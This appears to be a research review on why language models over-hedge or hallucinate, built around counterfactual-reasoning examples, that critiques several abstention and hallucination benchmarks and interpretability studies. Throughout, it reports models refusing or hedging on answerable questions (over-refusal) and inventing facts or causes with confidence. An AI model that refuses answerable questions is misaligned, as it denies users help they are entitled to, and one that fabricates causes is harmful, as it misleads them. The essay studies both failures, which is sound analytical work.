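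RiskEval counts against the idea that a model's stated confidence decides whether it answers, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the decision might follow an internal estimate the model doesn't report. RiskEval doesn't refute the idea of a threshold, since the threshold could be fixed.

### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

"I don't know" and "the facts don't settle it" express different doubts, but the threshold view treats confidence as one quantity. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in its answer reflects both doubts. He gave five fairly small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer. He measured confidence by the probabilities that each model assigned to the words of its answer.

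This confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84. It was much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. A model's confidence is about the same when it answers an answerable question wrongly as when it answers an unanswerable one. No threshold on that confidence can reject the unanswerable questions without also rejecting many answerable ones.

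Wagner recovered the missing information from the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while reading the question. A simple classifier trained on these reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier that saw only the words of the questions, without any language model, reached 0.87, so the result is less impressive than it looks. A harder test used CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. On that test, a classifier using the activations reached 0.69 to 0.73, while the models' confidence in their answers scored close to chance.

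Telling a model to be more careful can make it challenge sound questions as well as unsound ones. Wagner instructed Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering. The model had explicitly challenged none of the false premises before the instruction and challenged 74% of them after it, but it also challenged 57% of the questions that had nothing wrong with them. It objected to one of these by wrongly claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, challenged sound and unsound questions about equally often. Wagner concludes that the instruction moves the model's threshold without changing its knowledge.

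So the threshold view is right that an instruction can make these models object more but can't make them object to the right things. It is mistaken in treating a single threshold on confidence in the answer as enough for both kinds of doubt. Wagner also tried a policy with two thresholds, under which a model answers only if the question seems answerable and its answer seems right. With Llama-3.1-8B, this policy kept 75% of the right answers, compared with 31% for a threshold on confidence alone, under the same limits on both kinds of error. The test included only 16 right answers, though, so the difference is between 12 and 5.

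Merging the two signals into one score and setting a single threshold on it kept 13 of the 16. A defender of the single threshold could therefore say that it acts on a combined score. However, it's not clear from a low combined score what to do next. Looking up a fact may help a model that doubts its answer, but it won't help with a question that has no answer. Some tests blur the same distinction. The grading instructions for *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, count a reply as abstaining whether the answer is unknown to everyone or only to the model.

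### Refusing more without refusing too much

If models differed only in where they set the threshold, those that refuse more impossible requests should also refuse more solvable ones. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 openly available models 270 impossible programming requests. Some asked for a software package that doesn't exist, and others for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible. They also included 91 solvable requests, made by changing the impossible ones as little as possible.

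The models produced made-up code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%, with individual models' refusal rates ranging from 3% to 60%. But Dasu and colleagues found only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 replies to solvable requests across all 17 models. The models that refused most were evidently better at recognising impossible requests, and a stricter threshold alone would not have given them that ability.

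This result has two limitations. The solvable requests may have been so easy that even a model with a strict threshold would have answered them, in which case they can't show how strict each model was. The count also leaves out cases where a model used its whole output limit on reasoning and never replied. This happened with MiniMax-M3, the model that made up code least often, on 8 of the 91 solvable requests. Dasu and colleagues class these cases as a form of hallucination, but to a user they would look more like paralysis.

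Dasu and colleagues call a reply hedged if it warns that a package may not exist, or that a task may be impossible, and then provides the code anyway. Such replies made up a larger share of hallucinations in the models that hallucinated less. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings of the models, was −0.46. Because every hedged reply here is also a fabrication, the correlation describes how models fabricate. It doesn't show that hedging replaces fabrication as a threshold rises, or whether hedging on good requests increases.

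Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later learn to act on it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With 17 models, the p-value is 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The model that classified the replies also agreed with human labels on the type of hallucination only 67% of the time.

### From factual questions to counterfactuals

None of these experiments used counterfactual questions. The answers to SimpleQA questions can be looked up, RiskEval uses exam problems with known answers, and a package registry can show whether a package exists. Yona and colleagues explicitly exclude ambiguous questions. Some of Wagner's questions are closer to counterfactuals because they have no definite answer, but a question with a false assumption still differs from a counterfactual that lacks a fact.

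The threshold rule applies to any question with a right answer, as long as c is the model's confidence in its answer and not a probability stated in that answer. If a model is 99% sure that the alarm's chance of staying silent was 0.8, it should answer 0.8 even if t is 0.9.

The harder problem is that CONDITIONAL isn't a way of abstaining. Unlike "I don't know", it makes a claim about the story, and it is wrong if the facts do settle the matter. Suppose a model thinks there is a 50% chance that the right label is VALID, a 40% chance that it is CONDITIONAL and a 10% chance that it is INVALID. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and the expected scores are:

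- **VALID:** 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1
- **CONDITIONAL:** 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4
- **INVALID:** 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6
- **"I don't know":** 0

The cautious choice is "I don't know". CONDITIONAL is a worse bet here than VALID, although it sounds more careful, so raising the threshold would not make a model that understood the labels answer CONDITIONAL more often.

GPT-5.2's 92% could still come from a threshold if the model used CONDITIONAL to mean "I don't know", perhaps because it had no other way to abstain. Or it may have judged most of the stories to be open because it counted remote possibilities. Its reply about Bob's machine, which mentioned timers and secondary triggers, fits this second explanation better. In that case, its mistake would be counting possibilities that an ordinary reader ignores, and lowering the threshold for answering wouldn't correct it. Adding "I don't know" as a fourth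 option would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model that had been using CONDITIONAL to abstain should switch to it.

The threshold view also does not account for some hallucinations. The Stanford group's definition covers any answer that relies on an invented cause, even a correct one. For example, a model asked about the alarm with no timer could correctly say that the alarm would have stayed silent, but invent the claim that only the guard had a key to the room. The model would be right to be confident in its answer, so a threshold would let the reply through with the invented claim in it.

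## The case that models know more than they say

Wagner's classifiers could often detect from a model's activations whether a question had an answer, although the model's confidence was nearly the same either way. A model may therefore often compute the information it needs but fail to use it. If so, a model in paralysis has computed that the alarm would have stayed silent, but still answers "it depends". In hallucination, part of the network represents the fact that the story omits whether the timer fired, but the model still makes up the maintenance.

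Researchers usually say that a model knows an answer if it gives that answer when they ask in another way, or if a simple classifier can extract the answer from its activations. The second test is weaker because a network can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output. To check for an effect, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Adding a third option

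*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports a test of three models on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem had a set of facts and a conclusion that was either true or false. When the models could answer only "True" or "False", they got 79.4% right on average. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", they chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell to 59.5%. Ling and colleagues call this Abstention Inflation. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

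When the models had to answer the problems they had marked "Unknown", this time without that option, they got about 66% right, while guessing would give 50%. If they knew the answer to a share α of these problems and guessed the rest, then α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.66, so α is 0.32, or about a third. The share varied a lot. GPT-5.4-nano lost the most accuracy, falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two problem sets, but it got only 52.5% right when forced to answer the problems it had declined there, so it showed almost no sign of knowing the answers.

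The threshold view can explain much of this. A model might be about 66% sure of each answer it withheld, rather than certain of some and clueless about others. With a threshold of 0.75, it would then be right to decline them all. The averages also imply that the models were right about 91% of the time when they answered despite having "Unknown" as an option.

Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option itself causes the abstention. Their main evidence is that replacing "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. But one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty", which suggests it was unsure and chose the only option that could express this. The models also abstained more on problems that needed longer proofs, and they chose "Unknown" for 85% of the problems whose facts didn't settle the conclusion.

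When a model abstained, they also asked it whether it couldn't solve the problem or nobody could. At least 94.6% of the time, the models answered that nobody could, though every one of these problems had an answer. If models do the same with counterfactuals, GPT-5.2 may have been unsure of its own reasoning in some of the cases where it answered CONDITIONAL and reported a gap in the story.

Ling and colleagues also claim that the right answer is present inside the network until the last layers override it. Each layer of a language model adds to a running set of numbers, and the final set is converted into scores for the possible next words. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion at an earlier layer to show which word scores highest at that point. In the 33-layer model Olmo-3-7B, adding "Unknown" to the prompt sharply raised that word's score only in the last eight layers.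 The rise was largest in a version trained on examples of instructions and good replies, smaller in the base model, and very small in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

This shows where in the network "Unknown" becomes more likely, but not which answer, if any, it replaces. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they never read "True" or "False" from the middle layers and only infer that the right answer is there. Any word that a prompt lists as an option should become more likely by the last layer, whether or not the network had reached another answer first. The models' written reasoning adds little evidence. When a model chose "Unknown", a separate classifier judged that its reasoning pointed to the right answer 40.6% of the time and to the wrong one 37.4% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

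The problem may also shrink as models grow. Instruction training made small Gemma 4 models abstain more on solvable problems, but had little such effect on the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

In one CausalT5k case, golfers who use a particular brand of ball score better than others, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model may point this out and still conclude that the ball improves their scores. Geng and colleagues call this the detection–correction gap. On 1,000 cases about the effects of interventions, five models named the flaw in the causal claim in 77% to 91% of cases. In 48% to 55% of all cases, they named it but didn't correct their final answer, so they failed to act on 54% to 66% of the flaws they found.

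Another result in the same paper makes this one hard to interpret. On a different set of 1,360 intervention cases, each with a tempting but unsupported causal claim, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the claim only 1.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.7%. Yet on the first set, each model detected the flaw but failed to correct it in more than half of all cases. The two sets contain different cases, and the final answers may have been graded by different standards. Naming a flaw may also be a weak sign of knowledge, since a model can learn to mention confounding whenever someone makes a causal claim.

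*TRAPSBench*, by Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), has better controls. It contains 1,404 matched pairs of items built from simulated physics videos. The model can determine the answer to one item in each pair, but a single change makes the other unanswerable: a wall hides the collision, the video stops before a tumbling die settles, or the question itself has no answer. Sixteen models that accept video or images declined to answer between 3% and 49% of the unanswerable items. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 made-up answers from each of six models and found that 87% to 99% relied on things the video didn't show. This is close to the Stanford group's definition of hallucination, except that the model invents an observation instead of a cause.

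Most models did much better once the prompt told them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83% of the unanswerable items, up from 30%. Its accuracy on the answerable ones stayed at 72%, and it wrongly declined only 4.2% of them, up from 1.5%. Evidently it could already tell most of the answerable items from the unanswerable ones and needed only to be told to decline when it couldn't answer. The small model Gemma 4 E4B did worse, wrongly declining 25.6% of the answerable items, up from 2.8%. Llama-3.1-8B also did badly with a similar instruction in Wagner's experiment, where it challenged more than half of the sound questions.

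Pramono and colleagues also looked for the distinction inside three smaller models. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for one type of pair and tested it on another type, so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising a wall. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. The average was about the same when they restricted the unanswerable items to those for which the model had made up an answer. These figures somewhat overstate the classifier's performance, because each comes from whichever layer did best on that test.

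Pramono and colleagues tested whether the signal affects replies by computing the average difference between Qwen's activations for unanswerable and answerable items, then adding it at one layer while the model was answering. When the prompt invited "I don't know", this raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54%. With the ordinary prompt, abstention rose only from 0% to 1%. They describe the prompt as a gate that controls whether the signal reaches the reply. This gating was only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA-Video-7B, where the same change raised abstention from 13% to 50% under the ordinary prompt. The extra abstentions were all mistakes, because the items had answers. The experiment therefore shows that the signal can cause a model to abstain, but not that strengthening it improves the model's judgement.

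### Why the doubt might lose

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for how a model could answer a question even when its network contains a signal that the question has no answer. They studied ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on answerable questions, questions that nobody can answer, and questions whose supporting text lacks the necessary information.

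Just before a model writes its first word, it assigns every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues define the margin as the highest score among words that would begin an answer minus the highest score among words that would begin a refusal, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or refuse. By this measure, the models tried to answer about 30% of the unanswerable questions and declined 32% of the answerable ones.

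Each layer contains many small components, and the margin is roughly the sum of their contributions. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a dial that could turn it down or off. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the dials towards "on" and, in a separate run, towards "off", and picked out the components whose dials resisted. These made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Nguyen and colleagues describe the decision as follows:

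1. Over most of the network's depth, contributions in favour of answering build up, even for questions that the model will end up declining.
2. About 80% of the way through, components that favour abstaining start to have a large effect.
3. If they outweigh what has built up, the model declines. If they don't, it answers a question that parts of the network had marked as unanswerable.

Strengthening the components that favour abstaining by up to three times cut wrongful answers from about 30% to 20% but raised wrongful refusals from 32% to 42%. Strengthening the components that favour answering did the reverse. At these strengths, the effect looks like a shift in the threshold for answering. With much greater amplification, the answering components removed nearly all refusals, but the abstaining components could not stop all wrongful answers even at a thousand times their normal strength.

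When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favour answering, the models answered more often, whereas the picture of two opposing groups predicts that they would decline more often. About 32% of decisions flipped from declining to answering, and about 3% flipped the other way. The models also became much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These components evidently carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, and also make the model more likely to give one.

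The best evidence that the models had information they weren't using comes from a small network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the separate contributions of selected components. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin. A similar network that took the same number of randomly chosen components as input also scored about 69%. So the selected components contain useful information that is lost when the model adds all the contributions into one score.

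The small network reduced wrongful refusals from 32% to 13%. Wrongful answers fell only from about 30% to 25%, an estimate based on its overall accuracy that assumes the test questions were evenly split, as the reported error rates suggest. Most of the improvement was therefore in over-refusal, although the paper's aim is to explain hallucination.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work that traced some hallucinations to misfires in circuits that recognise people and other entities. For example, a model might treat a familiar name as a sign that it can answer. This could matter for counterfactuals about famous people. A model has plenty of information about Michael Jordan, but none of it settles how many championships he would have won with Portland.

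### Turning confidence up and down

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether low confidence causes a model to abstain. They gave SimpleQA questions four answer options and measured each model's confidence in its choice. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the models that the correct answer might be missing from some questions, although it was always listed.

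GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The lower its confidence had been the first time, the more likely it was to abstain. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

Even so, GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence when deciding which questions to decline. It declined more than half of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so if it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident, it should have got at least 80% of them right.

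Kumaran and colleagues ran a causal test on Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They averaged its activations over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, then took the difference. Adding this difference to Gemma's activations made it answer more often, and subtracting it made it answer less often. On a new set of questions, Gemma abstained 7.0% of the time at the strongest addition and 66.5% at the strongest subtraction. About half of the additional answers it gave at the strongest addition were right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing among four options, so Gemma had been withholding many right answers along with about as many wrong ones.

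A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because Kumaran and colleagues defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. The difference they added may therefore represent willingness to answer as well as confidence that the answer is right.

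They also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. This gives some support to the suspicion that RiskEval's models ignored penalties because its prompts never stated the threshold. But GPT-4o was still too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a stated threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the wording that produced the most abstention.

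Another test on Gemma counts against a strong version of the view that models know more than they say. Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted whether it would be right with an AUROC of 0.59, no better than the 0.62 for its ordinary confidence. After accounting for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found no remaining information about correctness that helped predict abstention. So Gemma had no hidden record of which answers were right, or at least none that affected when it abstained.

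This is compatible with the results on unanswerable questions. Wagner, Pramono and Nguyen found hidden information about whether a question has an answer, while Kumaran looked for hidden information about whether a particular answer is right. There is therefore better evidence that models detect an unanswerable question and answer it anyway than that they hold the right answer internally and hedge.

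### Errors that show no doubt

Models sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence even though they know the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) began with trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then put the same questions into slightly different settings, such as a child asking for help with a school project or one student quizzing another before a test. In these settings, the models got some of the questions wrong.

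For each model, Simhi and colleagues found the level of certainty that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it. In an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, about a fifth of the errors in the child's version had a probability of 0.9 or more. The same questions produced confident errors in both settings far more often than chance would predict. A system that withholds uncertain answers would let these errors through.

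These models had given the right answers earlier, so they did know more than they said. But their outputs contained no sign of doubt that anyone could use to catch the errors. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty only from outputs, using the probability of the answer or how much repeated answers varied in meaning. They didn't check the activations, which may have contained a sign of doubt. Until someone finds one, these errors are evidence against the claim that hallucination usually comes from doubt that is present inside the model but doesn't affect its answer.

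### What a test on counterfactuals would have to show

None of these studies tested counterfactual questions:

| Study | What the models had to judge | Did the tests include unsettled cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Conclusions of logic problems | Yes, in one follow-up |
| Geng and colleagues, on detection | Claims about the effects of interventions | Yes |
| Pramono and colleagues | Outcomes in simulated videos | Yes |
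| Nguyen and colleagues | General questions and questions about texts | Yes |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Facts, as multiple choice | No |
| Simhi and colleagues | Trivia | No |

A counterfactual version could use three variants of the alarm story. The first has no timer, the second has a timer but nobody knows whether it fired, and the third has a timer whose log shows that it didn't fire. The facts settle the counterfactual question in the first and third stories but not in the second. A classifier that responds only to the word "timer" would group the second with the third, while one that detects whether the facts settle the question would group the first with the third.

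To test whether a model knows the answer but hedges, researchers could collect the settled stories to which it replies CONDITIONAL and ask again without that option. If it then did much better than guessing, that would show that the answer was available to it, but not that it had suppressed the answer. If forced to choose, GPT-5.2 might say that Bob's machine would have stayed silent, even if it still interprets the story as leaving room for a hidden trigger. Its mistake, if it is one, would then be in how strictly it reads the story. Researchers would also have to show, from the model's responses or activations, that it treats the story as settled.

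To show that a model registers a gap and fills it anyway, researchers would need to find that its activations mark the second story as unsettled even when it invents the maintenance. They should then be able to strengthen that signal and stop the invention without making the model hedge on the other two stories. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the components that favour abstaining, hallucination fell but paralysis rose. Raising the model's threshold for answering would have the same effect.

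Even a reliable signal of this kind would miss a cause that the model invents to explain a correct answer, such as the claim that only the guard had a key to the room. In the story with no timer, the facts settle the answer, so there is no missing information for the signal to detect. To catch the invented key, researchers would need a separate signal for whether the story contains the cause the model is about to cite.

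## Whether the two failures can be told apart

A model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it tends towards paralysis or hallucination. Suppose two models label the same 100 invented counterfactual claims, of which 40 are valid, 30 are invalid, and 30 depend on a missing fact:

| Correct label | Cases | Model A's labels | Model B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 40 | 20 VALID, 20 CONDITIONAL | 38 VALID, 2 INVALID |
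| INVALID | 30 | 15 INVALID, 15 CONDITIONAL | 25 INVALID, 5 VALID |
| CONDITIONAL | 30 | 30 CONDITIONAL | 2 CONDITIONAL, 28 VALID or INVALID |

Both models get 65 cases right, but they make different errors. Model A over-hedges on 35 of the 70 determinate cases. Model B never over-hedges, but it over-commits on 28 of the 30 open cases, giving a definite label when the facts don't settle the matter.

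The two models tie only because of the mix of cases. If each model behaved as it did here on a set with 10 open cases in 100, A would score 55% and B about 82%. With 50 open cases, A would score 75% and B about 48%. The share of open cases therefore determines which failure looks worse.

Geng and colleagues split accuracy into two scores. Utility is the share of valid claims that a model accepts, and Safety is the share of invalid claims that it rejects. Model A scores 50% on both, while Model B scores 95% and 83%. Neither score includes the open cases, so B looks nearly faultless. Safety also counts hedging on an invalid claim as accepting it, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model endorsed most of the invalid claims. GPT-5.2 had a Safety score of only 20% on Chang's 100 counterfactual items, but it can't have endorsed more than eight of them, because it answered CONDITIONAL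 to the other 92.

A full table of labels separates over-hedging from over-commitment, as long as the annotators are right about which cases are open, but it can't identify hallucination. Suppose one of B's 28 errors concerns the alarm whose timer may or may not have fired. B gives the label VALID to the claim that the alarm would have stayed silent without the guard's press. It might have invented the maintenance that switched the timer off, overlooked the timer, or guessed. Only the first is hallucination. B may also have invented causes to support some of its 65 correct labels.

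Model A's 35 wrong CONDITIONAL labels are ambiguous too. Some may reflect over-hedging, others fatalism, and a few may be warranted hedges on questions the annotators mislabeled. The labels alone are therefore not enough to tell these cases apart.

### Questions with computed answers

Testers who compute the right answers can rely less on annotators. Chen, Singh and colleagues did this in *CounterBench*, a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions based on small causal models in which fixed rules determine every event. A typical question states that X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to an outcome Y, then asks whether Y would occur without X. The events have nonsense names such as "Ziklo", so a model can't answer from memory. Half the answers are yes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

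Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested did little better than that. GPT-4o scored 52.8%, and GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. Newer models do much better. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 77% and 86% for six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Chen and colleagues also told models to write out the causal links before answering, then examined where the reasoning went wrong. In 86% of the errors, the model had the links right but worked out the consequences incorrectly, which is neither paralysis nor hallucination. Another 12% came from getting the links or the given facts wrong, and this group would include any invented causes. In the remaining 2%, the final answer contradicted the model's own result.

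CounterBench can't measure over-commitment, because every question has a definite answer. It doesn't measure over-hedging well either. Chen and colleagues sort replies into "Yes", "No" and "Incomprehensible", which includes both ambiguous and blank replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 39.8%, worse than a model that always says yes, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it was systematically wrong or many of its replies were classed as incomprehensible.

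The computed answers also depend on the ordinary assumption that the question lists every cause. The sample questions don't say that X is the only cause of V1, so "No, Y would not occur without X" is correct only if the reader makes this assumption. GPT-5.2 did not make the same assumption about Bob's button.

Open questions would be easy to add. Suppose X and V1 together cause Y, and X did not happen. If the question includes the fact that V1 happened, then Y would have occurred if X had. If the tester deletes that fact, the answer depends on whether V1 happened, which the reader can't know. A set of such pairs would measure both over-hedging and over-commitment, and the computer could supply the third label too.

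### Making the model choose

When a model declines to answer, a tester can insist on an answer and ask how confident the model is in it. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) did this with questions that nobody could answer from the text provided. They used recordings of 51 people reading neutral sentences, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", while keeping one hand in cold or warm water. Seven models were given only the transcripts and had to rate each speaker's pain from 1 to 10.

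De and Pavuluri checked that the transcripts contained no useful information about pain. They trained two simple classifiers of the same kind, one on the words and one on the sound of the voice, and tested both on speakers who weren't in the training data. The classifier trained on sound detected pain with an AUROC of 0.62, while the one trained on words scored 0.49, about chance.

With ordinary prompts, the models declined to rate these transcripts between 91% and 100% of the time. De and Pavuluri then pressured them with several sets of prompts, each with three wordings. In one set, they told the models that a physician needed a number immediately and that abstaining was not an option. In another, the user suggested that the pain was about 8 out of 10. The table shows confident ratings, meaning those where the model stated a confidence of at least 0.7, as a share of all trials.

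| Model | Declined, physician prompts: average (range) | Confident rating, physician prompts | Confident rating, suggestion of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% (0–45%) | 76% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% (29–45%) | 53% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% (18–100%) | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% (14–92%) | 15% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% (29–100%) | 0% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% (90–100%) | 0% | 3% |
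| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% (92–100%) | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini declined about equally often under the physician prompts, so a test that counted only abstentions would give them similar scores. But more than a third of the ratings GPT-4o mini gave were confident, compared with about 2% of GPT-5.2's. When a model has been told it must answer, a low-confidence rating is a guess made on request, while a confident rating is a fabrication because the transcript can't support it. For example, one model rated the words "10 inches" as a pain of 10, with a confidence of 1.0.

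The ranges in the table also show that results from a single prompt can be misleading. GPT-5.2 declined 18% of the time with one wording of the physician prompt and 100% of the time with another.

De and Pavuluri conclude that only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B fabricate confidently. This is true for the physician prompts but not for the prompts suggesting that the pain was about 8, where GPT-4o mini gave confident ratings four times as often as Gemini. Which models fabricate seems to depend partly on the kind of pressure.

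The same method could be used on the alarm with the timer. When prompted for a definite answer, a model that first answered CONDITIONAL might guess that the alarm would have stayed silent, with 55% confidence. Another might give the same answer with 95% confidence and justify it with a made-up detail, that the guard had switched off the timer.

However, confidence is harder to interpret here than in the pain experiment. Speakers rated their pain as 1 in 47% of the recordings, so a reader with only a transcript could not justify much more than 47% confidence in any rating. Counterfactual stories rarely include a figure like this. If such timers seldom fire, a model might be 80% confident that the alarm would have stayed silent without having invented anything. The models in the pain experiment also reported their confidence themselves, and these reports may not match the probabilities they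 assign internally.

### The spread of probability

For multiple-choice questions, testers can sometimes read the probability that a model assigns to each option, and then they don't need to force a choice. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that uses all of these probabilities. Write p for the probability of the correct answer, w for the total probability of the wrong answers, and k for the probability of "I don't know". In its default form, the Distributional Correctness Score is:

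(p − w) × (1 − k)

The score runs from −1, for complete confidence in a wrong answer, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one. A model that puts all its confidence in "I don't know" scores 0.

Suppose two models each assign 40% to the right answer. The first puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. A score based only on the probability of the right answer would be the same for both models.

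Burns tested six small models on 12 existing benchmarks. On half of them, every model had a negative average. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model's ordinary accuracy on that test was 68%.

Accuracy can hide whether a model answered wrongly or abstained. Llama 3.2 3B got 0% on COPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning with two possible answers per question, yet its average Distributional Correctness Score was slightly positive, at 0.03. The score would have been negative if the model had always preferred the wrong answer, so its first choice on at least some questions must have been "I don't know". Burns attributes the 0% to a failure to follow the format, but the model may also have been abstaining on questions it could have answered.

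To use the score on counterfactuals, a tester has to decide how to treat CONDITIONAL. For the alarm with no timer, a model might assign 40% to VALID, the correct answer, 50% to CONDITIONAL, 5% to INVALID and 5% to "I don't know". If CONDITIONAL counts as a wrong answer, the model scores (0.40 − 0.55) × 0.95 = −0.14. If it counts as abstaining, the model scores (0.40 − 0.05) × 0.45 = 0.16. Counting it as wrong is better, because CONDITIONAL is a false claim here.

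Even then, the score doesn't distinguish over-hedging from other errors. The model would get the same −0.14 if it had put 50% on INVALID and 5% on CONDITIONAL. The four probabilities show which wrong label the model favours and by how much.

A model can also raise its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a model thinks a claim has a 60% chance of being VALID and a 40% chance of being INVALID. If it reports those probabilities, it scores 0.2 when the claim is valid and −0.2 when it isn't, so its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it puts 100% on VALID instead, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Burns designed the score to discourage confident errors, not to elicit honest probabilities, but training a model on it could make the model overconfident.

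The method is also limited to a fixed list of answers. It can show that a model strongly favours VALID, but not which cause the model would cite to support that answer.

### Reading the reasons

Someone has to compare a model's explanation with the story to find an invented cause. WhatIfBench, the benchmark that Wang, Du and colleagues introduced, at least examines explanations. It has 220 open-ended questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Most have no single right outcome, so Wang, Du and colleagues grade how well the answer explains its conclusions. Their grading method, PRISM, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and has four steps:

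1. Split the answer into separate claims, and draw an arrow wherever it presents one claim as leading to another.
2. Check each causal arrow, and give it 1 if the text of the answer supports it and 0 if not. The average is the Process Metric.
3. Score the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The average, as a percentage, is the Rubric Metric.
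4. Average the two metrics.

GPT-5.5 did best of the six leading models tested, with 64.62%, and the others scored between 52% and 59%. Wang, Du and colleagues also classified the faults in answers that scored below 60. An answer could have several faults:

| Fault | Share of weak answers, by model |
|---|---|
| Causal gap: an unsupported link or a missing step | 49–70% |
| Fragmentation: a long chain of consequences that breaks up | 37–55% |
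| Missing mechanism: too little detail about how a change takes effect | 19–57% |
| Premise drift: departing from the imagined change | 15–39% |
| Rubric misalignment: failing the question's own criteria | 16–55% |

Causal gaps were the most common fault in every model. This category includes both steps a model left out and links it failed to support, so it doesn't measure hallucination.

A more serious problem is that the Process Metric checks whether the answer states a link, not whether the link is true. If a model writes that the alarm would have stayed silent because the guard had switched off the timer for maintenance, the link from the maintenance to the silence gets full marks, while a true link that the answer leaves unstated gets none. A clear and coherent fabrication can therefore score well on this metric. The Rubric Metric penalises unsupported leaps and overconfident speculation,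 so it may catch some of these cases. Wang, Du and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM doesn't establish whether a causal claim is true of the world.

PRISM would give a fatalistic reply a low score, because "nobody can know" contains no causal arrows and so scores 0 on the Process Metric, but it would also give any other empty answer a low score. Wang, Du and colleagues found that replies that merely restated the question scored 6%. WhatIfBench also wasn't designed to include cases where the facts determine a single answer, so it can't be used to measure how often a model hedges when it shouldn't.

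The final score may mostly reflect general ability. Its ranking of the six models had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of model performance, while CounterBench's ranking had a correlation of only 0.37. These correlations are rough because they come from six models, but a score that rises with general ability is little help in telling which of the two failures a model is prone to.

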